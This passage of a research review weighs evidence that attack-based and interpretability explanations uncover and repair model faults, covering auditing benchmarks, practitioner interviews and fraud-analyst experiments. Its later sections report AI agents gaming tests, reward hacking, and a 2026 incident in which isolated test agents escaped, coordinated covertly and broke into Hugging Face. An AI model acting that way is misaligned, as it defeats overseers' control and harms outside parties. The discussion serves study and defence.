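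In the three most successful versions, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three tools, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

The overall figures combine two ways of planting a behaviour that gave very different results. On models that had learned from documents, text continuation succeeded in 87% of runs with the weaker training against disclosure and 83% with the stronger training. But on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

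The first group may have been easy for a reason that doesn't apply to most real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of those models on 40,000 documents describing its behaviour, so a tool that makes the model continue text could make it reproduce that description. The referral model's training data would contain thousands of letters with the clinic's closing line, but probably no document saying that the line makes the model answer "urgent", so in this respect it is more like the models that learned from conversations.

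One success did involve a trace of the training examples. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers had to write the user's next message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the version that was trained on conversations and had weaker training against disclosure, but it rarely did so with ordinary chat. None of the tools that read or changed internal activations helped with this behaviour.

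Those tools did help in other cases. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe. For a model biased against AI regulation, features about governance and criticism of government led the agent to test the right subject, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with either of two prompting tools, which needed no access to the model's internals, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

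Sometimes the agent had evidence of the fault but still missed it. One model wrote code that passed only the specific tests it was given. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The transcripts described this, but the agent reported flattery instead.

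We can't tell from AuditBench how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was told so in its instructions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them, and identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. However, the researchers had not trained these three to hide what they were doing.

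None of the twelve tools in AuditBench was an optimised prompt search, so the benchmark doesn't show whether one would do better or worse. Adding one would be awkward because the search needs a target, and an agent that could specify the right target would already have largely worked out what was wrong with the model. A search could be more useful once the agent has a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is that a model favours Anthropic researchers, for instance, the agent could search for the wording that produces the strongest praise, then remove the company's name and see whether the praise stops.

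## What do practitioners say they use to find and explain failures?

Researchers have interviewed engineers about how they explain models and, separately, about how they defend models against attacks. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, 2019) asked organisations which explanations they use and who sees them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) watched data scientists work with two explanation tools. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (*Faulty or Ready?*, 2023) asked engineers how they would decide whether an image classifier was fit to release. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020) asked about security.

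| Study | Participants | Sector | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 20 data scientists who used no explanation tools, and about 30 people at about 20 other organisations | Technology and finance in the first group, mixed in the second | What do you need from explanations, or how do you use them? |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, with a developer and a security specialist at each | 22 in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care | How do you protect your models from attackers? |
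| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists observed at work, 197 surveyed | A large technology company, plus volunteers from social media | What do these plots tell you about the model? |
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners from 17 organisations | Mixed, including medical imaging, airport security and banking | What would you do with this (imaginary) classifier? |

The samples are small and lean towards large organisations. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out start-ups, and 18 of their 28 organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 people, all recruited from one company. Most of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Smaller firms presumably have less time for explanation tools, so these studies may overstate how common the tools are.

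### Who the explanations are for

Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers use explanations mostly to check their own models before release. The paper lists eight deployed uses, and engineers are the audience for five of them. One company used heatmaps to inspect a detector for raised cheeks in videos of drivers. The maps highlighted the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This looks like a real shortcut, and the engineers could recognise it because they already knew which part of the face the detector should use. Covering the mouth and measuring how the detector's output changed would have given them better evidence that it relied on the mouth.

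In the 2023 interviews, 17 of the 18 practitioners talked about which features a model uses. Some looked through heatmaps for objects that shouldn't matter. The more experienced ones also used the overall shape of the maps to judge whether a model had merely memorised its training images. But most started from the classifier's errors, and three-quarters of those with moderate or extensive experience discussed searching for hidden faults only when the interviewer brought it up. The earlier Delft study of bird classifiers found the same habit.

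Practitioners mainly described monitoring after release as something they would like to have. Data scientists without explanation tools told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted to be warned when incoming data drifted away from the training data, and to know whether the model relied on the drifting features. Balayn and colleagues asked only about the period before release.

Practitioners also use explanations to reassure people. Financial firms must audit their models internally, and their data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound. One research scientist said that managers had promoted explanations heavily, and Bhatt and colleagues add that using them sometimes became a formality. Most practitioners in the 2023 study used heatmaps to discuss a model's performance with clients or colleagues. A plausible heatmap works well for this whether or not it is faithful,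 so we can learn little from this frequent use about whether heatmaps find faults.

The other three uses in Bhatt and colleagues' list were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, who make decisions with a model's help. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by those decisions. Some explanations took too long to compute, some could reveal private training data, and many disagreed with what experts expected. A year later, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues brought academics, companies, lawyers and policymakers together for a day to discuss what outsiders need from explanations (*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, 2020).

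### How often attacks appear

Six of the eight deployments used feature attribution, one used counterfactual explanation and one used an adversarial attack. The company using the attack screens uploaded images for adult and violent content. Its quality-assurance team searches for the smallest change that lets an image evade the detector, and averages the size of that change over a random sample of test images. Engineers use the average to compare candidate models.

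This is a robustness score, not an attack-derived explanation. If it takes an average change of 2.0 to fool one detector and 3.0 to fool another, the engineer learns that the second is harder to fool, but not what either relies on. The company also reported that its more robust models had more convincing heatmaps. This fits the research on robust models, but it is a judgement of how plausible the heatmaps look.

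Two other organisations came closer to explaining a model with an attack. One, which moderates text, ranks the words in a post by how strongly they affect a sentiment classifier, then alters the top-ranked words until the classifier changes its answer. Bhatt and colleagues appear to count this as a use of feature attribution. The resulting list of words could reveal a shortcut. The other searches for changes to applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, that would alter a model's output. It wants to tell applicants how to correct their errors, and its engineers also calculate a robustness score from the average size of the changes. Bhatt and colleagues don't report that any of the three organisations found a spurious correlation this way.

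None of the 18 practitioners in the 2023 study described using an attack to explain a model, and only a few mentioned robustness. The study mentions a method by Singla and colleagues, apparently Barlow, that engineers could have used, but the only research software the practitioners named was TensorBoard, which plots a model's progress during training. Near the end of each interview, the researchers showed examples of explanations to prompt further ideas, but none of the ones they name is an attack. They name heatmaps, TCAV and SECA, a tool that describes a model's behaviour in words.

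The security interviews covered attacks only as threats. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most damage, ten respondents chose poisoned training data and two chose adversarial examples. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to protect their systems, though the paper's introduction puts this figure at 25 of 28. The researchers deliberately excluded failures that occur without an attacker, such as a classifier that stops working at a new hospital.

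More recent security research covers similar questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses industry interviews to test whether people's backgrounds affect their concern about attacks, whether they learn about attacks from hacking competitions, whether company policies are adequate, and whether time, ethics and money affect what companies adopt. None of these hypotheses is about using an attack to learn what a model relies on.

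So attacks appear rarely, but no study in the table set out to ask about them as a means of explanation. Someone who runs an attack during testing may not think to mention it when an interviewer asks about explanations. The figures also come from teams that worked mainly with images and tabular data between 2019 and 2023. We can't apply them to teams that build products on language models, for whom trying prompts is an ordinary part of testing.

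### Why engineers keep a tool or drop it

Over half of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' second group favoured influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them. That organisation, which works in insurance, wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar people. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who affected everyone's price but weren't similar to other drivers. Asking people only which method they prefer would therefore overstate how well influence functions work in practice.

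The company with the driver videos found heatmaps useful on very small datasets, but it had 100 million frames. Averaging heatmaps across frames is meaningless because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in another. The company considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to label each group. An attack that produces one edited image at a time would have the same problem.

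Some organisations judge an explanation by whether it agrees with an expert. A firm that explains credit models preferred Shapley values to LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, partly because LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues cite research showing that LIME's results can vary with the random samples it draws, which is a good reason to distrust it. Disagreement with an expert is a weaker reason, because it may be the first sign that the model has learned a shortcut.

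Other engineers see no need for an explanation once a model is accurate. One practitioner in the 2023 study said that at 99.9% accuracy, "I don't look at the saliency maps anymore". A few argued that using an irrelevant feature isn't an error as long as the answers are right, and that new data from where the model is used would expose any real problem. This is reasonable if such data exist, but it would miss a shortcut that works in both the original and the new data.

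Balayn and colleagues say practitioners neglect research tools because they don't know about them. That is probably part of the reason, but when the researchers showed experienced participants an unfamiliar kind of explanation, only half could imagine using it. People with little experience of computer vision also couldn't see what to do with a heatmap.

Testing a suspected fault was also uncommon. Only three of the 18 practitioners described checking one by masking part of an image or finding images with and without the suspected feature. Most would change the data or the model, retrain, and see whether the results improved. An explanation derived from an attack would be of limited use in this workflow, because someone has to test what it suggests. The practitioners were describing what they would do with an imaginary classifier, though. With a real one, they might test less because of a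 deadline, or be more careful because users were at risk.

### What data scientists do with a tool in front of them

Kaur and colleagues compared what people say with what they do. They gave each of 11 data scientists a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up curves, one per feature, that people can plot and read. The other five used SHAP, a software package that computes approximate Shapley values.

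The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age in the dataset. The model then predicted higher incomes at exactly 38, a fault much like the hospital tag.

The plot showed a spike at 38, and one question asked directly about age and income. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as doubt. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

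Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of six issues, but this overstates what they learned from the plots. The two issues they noticed most often were that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today and that 20 misclassified people are too few to show how to improve a model. An experienced data scientist could raise both without reading a plot. The other four issues were in the data itself, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%). Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Most would probably have said yes if an interviewer had just asked whether the tools helped them understand the model.

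In the larger survey, about half of the 197 respondents saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Some respondents relied on the accuracy figures and their own experience, and several people observed in the first study trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

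Every participant in both studies had an explanation tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped or hurt compared with ordinary checks of the data. They also worked with unfamiliar data and had no colleagues to consult. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a team is finding its model's faults because it says it uses SHAP.

### Three fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) measured whether explanations improve decisions. They worked with Feedzai, a financial technology company, and three professional analysts who review purchases from an online shop. A model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts mostly review those in between. They can approve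 a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would lose. With the values the researchers chose, it works out as

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of the legitimate purchases that analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of the fraud they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 includes the value of each legitimate purchase once, plus three times that value in expected future business. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs $300, while declining a legitimate one costs $80. The cost of declining is lower because many customers will pay another way or come back later.

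The analysts saw 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. In two of these conditions, the explanations were fake and listed either random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49.3% |
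| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 29.9% |

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are feature attribution methods for models made of decision trees. The analysts were faster with the score, mainly because they passed fewer purchases to a senior colleague, and the researchers counted each of those as ten minutes. None of the three real explanations reduced the revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made decisions significantly slower. The analysts still felt better informed with a real explanation, and said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were less confident with the fake explanations, so they could tell something was wrong,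 but they lost about as much revenue with them as with the real ones.

The differences in revenue between the explanations and the score alone were not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the fakes last, so some of the differences in speed may reflect practice at ignoring explanations.

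An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had a more favourable result. The score lowered the analysts' accuracy, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half the purchases were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and the measure counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both, along with the sample size and the analysts' options, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit.

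Chen and Talwalkar (2023) conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. They describe an experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Explanations made participants more confident but significantly worsened their decisions. Highlighting passages the two documents shared, which required no explanation of the model, worked better than either the explanations or the model's score alone.

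Their conclusion is broader than two tasks can support, and it doesn't extend to debugging. The fraud analysts had to judge individual purchases, not find out whether the model relied on something it shouldn't, and none of the explanations came from an attack. An engineer could learn something important from an explanation that is useless to an analyst with a minute to spare. But the explanation might also make her more confident without helping her find more faults, and an interview about which tools she uses wouldn't show which had happened.

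## Has attack-based diagnosis changed how models are built?

Interviews can't establish that a tool improved a model, but the record of a repair sometimes can. To credit an attack with an improvement, we would want evidence of four things:

- **Discovery:** the attack revealed a fault that nobody had planted or already knew about.
- **Confirmation:** someone tested the suspected cause on the model itself.
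- **Change:** the developers altered the model, its training data or the way they released it.
- **Check:** they tested whether the fault had gone and whether the change had caused a new one.

Suppose the engineer sees a hospital tag in a counterfactual image, crops the tags out of her X-rays, retrains the knee classifier and gets a better score at a second hospital. Unless she confirmed that the old classifier relied on the tag, the score may have risen for some other reason, such as a luckier training run. Cropping the tags was sensible, but she can't know whether it fixed the problem without checking the new classifier.

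A research network can meet this standard if nobody planted its fault, but repairing one doesn't show that anyone builds products differently.

### Few unknown faults by 2023

Casper and colleagues began their 2023 benchmark paper by noting "comparatively few cases" in which interpretability tools had identified previously unknown bugs. They blamed this partly on tools that depend on a dataset, and added that a user who has the data may learn as much by looking directly at how the network handles it.

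This observation comes from people who know the field rather than from a count, and it covers all interpretability tools, not just attacks. Dependence on datasets also explains only part of the problem. The shortcuts in medical imaging usually appeared in thousands of the researchers' own images, and people overlooked them because a marker or a pink tint didn't look suspicious.

A low count could also leave out some useful work. When several methods reveal the same fault, as they did with the marker in the COVID-19 X-rays, the discovery can't be credited to any one of them.

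### How far the documented cases get

The table applies the standard to cases from earlier sections. It leaves out trojans and auditing games, because somebody already knew the answer.

| Case | Discovery by an attack | Confirmation | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on an envelope (Casper and colleagues) | Yes | Partly; pasted cats changed the answer | None reported | None reported |
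| Purses without buckles (Singla and colleagues) | Partly; the attack helped people name the feature | No; correlation only | Proposed | No |
| "Nobody" as a trigger word (Wallace and colleagues) | No; already known | Partly; it matched the training data | No | No |
| Hummingbird feeders (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Yes, using a robust proxy | Yes, with real photographs | Yes | Yes; a small gain on the ordinary network |
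| Pink tint in skin photographs (DeGrave and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Left to developers | No |
| Links between chest diseases (Cooke and colleagues) | No; suspected beforehand, and the classifier did not guide the edits | Partly | Yes, in a new classifier | Yes; better scores, but a new fault |

Only the bird-feeder case has evidence of all four. The researchers tested their suspicion on real photographs, then blocked the internal directions that seemed responsible for the spurious features in their collection.

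On their measure of resistance to such features, the repair closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score for the robust network on which they ran the search. It closed only 6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the kind of network most engineers use. Both are research networks, so this case shows that someone can complete the whole sequence, but not that developers have adopted it.

The melanoma audit has better evidence of finding problems, and two of the systems it examined were apps anyone could download. It didn't include repairs because the researchers didn't control the apps.

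Singla and colleagues proposed repairing the model by adding training photographs of monasteries with more varied backgrounds and of Rhodesian ridgebacks without collars, and by masking the buckles on purses and the markings on syringes in the training images. Masking is riskier because it would remove a genuine feature of purses based only on a correlation, which could lower the model's accuracy without fixing anything.

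### Changing a model without explaining the failure

Developers can also use an attack purely as a test. They run it, count how often the model fails, and change the training until the count falls. For this to work, only the flip claim has to be true, that the input changes the output. Testing this way can lead to large changes in a model without anyone learning why it failed.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, applied this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. It used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train these behaviours out of small, openly available language models. One of the behaviours was complying with *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. The tests disguised requests by adding an adversarial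 suffix, using a role-play persona or rewording them.

For each test $b$, let $s_b^0$ be the model's safety score before training and $s_b$ its score afterwards, where 1 is perfect. The share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0},$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a model resists 60% of suffix attacks before training and 80% afterwards. Its share is 0.5. If it improves equally on role-play and not at all on rewording, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0. A method that teaches the model only to recognise strange suffixes therefore earns nothing.

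The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored each trained model and rejected any that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The methods chosen for wider testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they did better than the untrained models in almost all audits with Petri, the automated auditing tool.

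Few of the image studies checked a change this thoroughly. But the benchmarks defined the faults in advance, so the agents discovered none, and the procedure has no separate step for confirming a cause. An agent reads the literature, proposes a method, writes a short paper about it, trains the model and receives a score. The paper's motivation may well contain a theory of why the model fails, but the ranking depends on the score, so a method based on a mistaken theory can still rank first.

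In the work on jailbreaks, knowledge of a mechanism did help determine the repair. The agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a "refusal direction", based on earlier research that traced refusal in language models to a single direction in their internal activations. But the agents found this explanation in the literature and did not work it out from the attacks they were trying to resist.

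Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This doesn't show that diagnosis is unnecessary, because the researchers had little chance to diagnose anything. They had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Each of their ideas also competed with the best of about 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

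In another of their results, though, the method did not generalise when the agents optimised against a single benchmark. Training can remove a failure from one test without removing its cause, but this is less likely when several different tests are used. A varied set of tests therefore partly substitutes for a confirmed cause, because it rules out repairs that are too narrow. However, someone has to know the fault well already to build such a set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. The engineer with the hospital tag has this problem.

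*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a related danger, that automated research may look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then trust a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues answer that they judge their repairs by fixed benchmarks rather than by an agent's arguments. This protects against bad arguments better than against bad tests, and they concede that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

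The agents sometimes gamed the tests. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a method that they reported, but a test is less reliable the easier it is to game.

In their last experiment, the closest to product development, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model's score in the Petri audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its own full training, scored 72%. The agent had optimised the audit score directly, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The experiment suggests that developers could repair known faults this way,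 but it did not produce the released model.

### Explaining a failure from the agents' own records

A failure at OpenAI in July 2026 shows another way an explanation can lead to change. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The models were the attackers, and nobody was searching for inputs that would change their output. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other and from the internet escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

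*Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. After the break-in, METR used the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

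METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as proof of success, but they wrongly inferred from a published paper that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

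An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI had not used a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes alone.

A mistake like this, which developed over days and spread between agents, would be hard to find by attacking the input. Changing a few words of the instructions might flip a decision, but the investigators would still have to work out why those words mattered, whereas they can read the belief directly in the transcripts.

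Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but here the agents' actions support it. Some set up scripts to report how the scoring ran after they had submitted their answers, when the information could no longer help them. That makes sense if they were trying to learn about the scoring on behalf of other agents.

The explanation still lacks an important test. If the agents attacked because of their belief about transcripts, knowing the real scoring rules should have given them much less reason to break into Hugging Face. METR could not test this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had powered some of the attacking agents. METR found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the examples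 METR found were small tests.

How the behaviour arose in training was outside METR's remit. OpenAI took up that question in its own technical report on the incident. In its evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

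This strongly links impossible or very hard tasks to the behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time. Agents with hard tasks presumably worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Rerunning the evaluation with only solvable tasks and the same time limits would help separate the two effects.

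OpenAI also traced similar behaviour back through training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness that let it reach the hidden program, copied the answer and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often over time. Unauthorised communication between them stayed about as frequent but became more serious. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents led to rewards.

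Some of OpenAI's planned changes to training follow from this diagnosis of a real failure, although the company notes that many of its methods were in development before the incident. OpenAI says it is expanding training on interactions between agents so that they resist messages from unverified channels, and is reducing behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders. It is also isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring the reasoning of more models.

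The checks in the report cover safeguards around the models rather than retraining. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts tested. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These results suggest that safeguards can contain the behaviour, but they don't show that retraining removes it. OpenAI already had the product safeguards, so they were not a response to the diagnosis.

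This case has a real failure, a well-supported explanation and a set of changes, but the cause still needs to be tested by experiment, and the new training hasn't been tested either. The investigators also didn't use attack-derived explanations. They had records of what the agents did and wrote, which an image classifier doesn't produce.

### Repairs that nobody publishes

The available software gives some indication of which methods could have reached ordinary development. Casper and colleagues took all 16 of their feature attribution methods from the software library Captum and used another library, Lucent, for feature visualisation, so at least one kind of search-based explanation was available in a shared package by 2023. For newer methods such as SNAFUE and Barlow, the researchers released their own code. That lets other people try the methods, but it doesn't show that any company uses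 them, and the practitioners in the interviews rarely mentioned research tools.

A company could have used such a tool to find a shortcut, repaired it before release and told nobody. Even after a public break-in, OpenAI kept the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private version had more than 100. A developer who quietly fixes a classifier that reads hospital tags has much less reason to publish the details, and some reason not to, because customers would learn that an earlier version had the fault.

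The lack of a published product repair is therefore weak evidence that attack-derived explanations have failed in practice. A company could show whether such an explanation helped repair one model by publishing the image or prompt that made it suspect a fault, the test that confirmed the fault, and the results before and after the repair.
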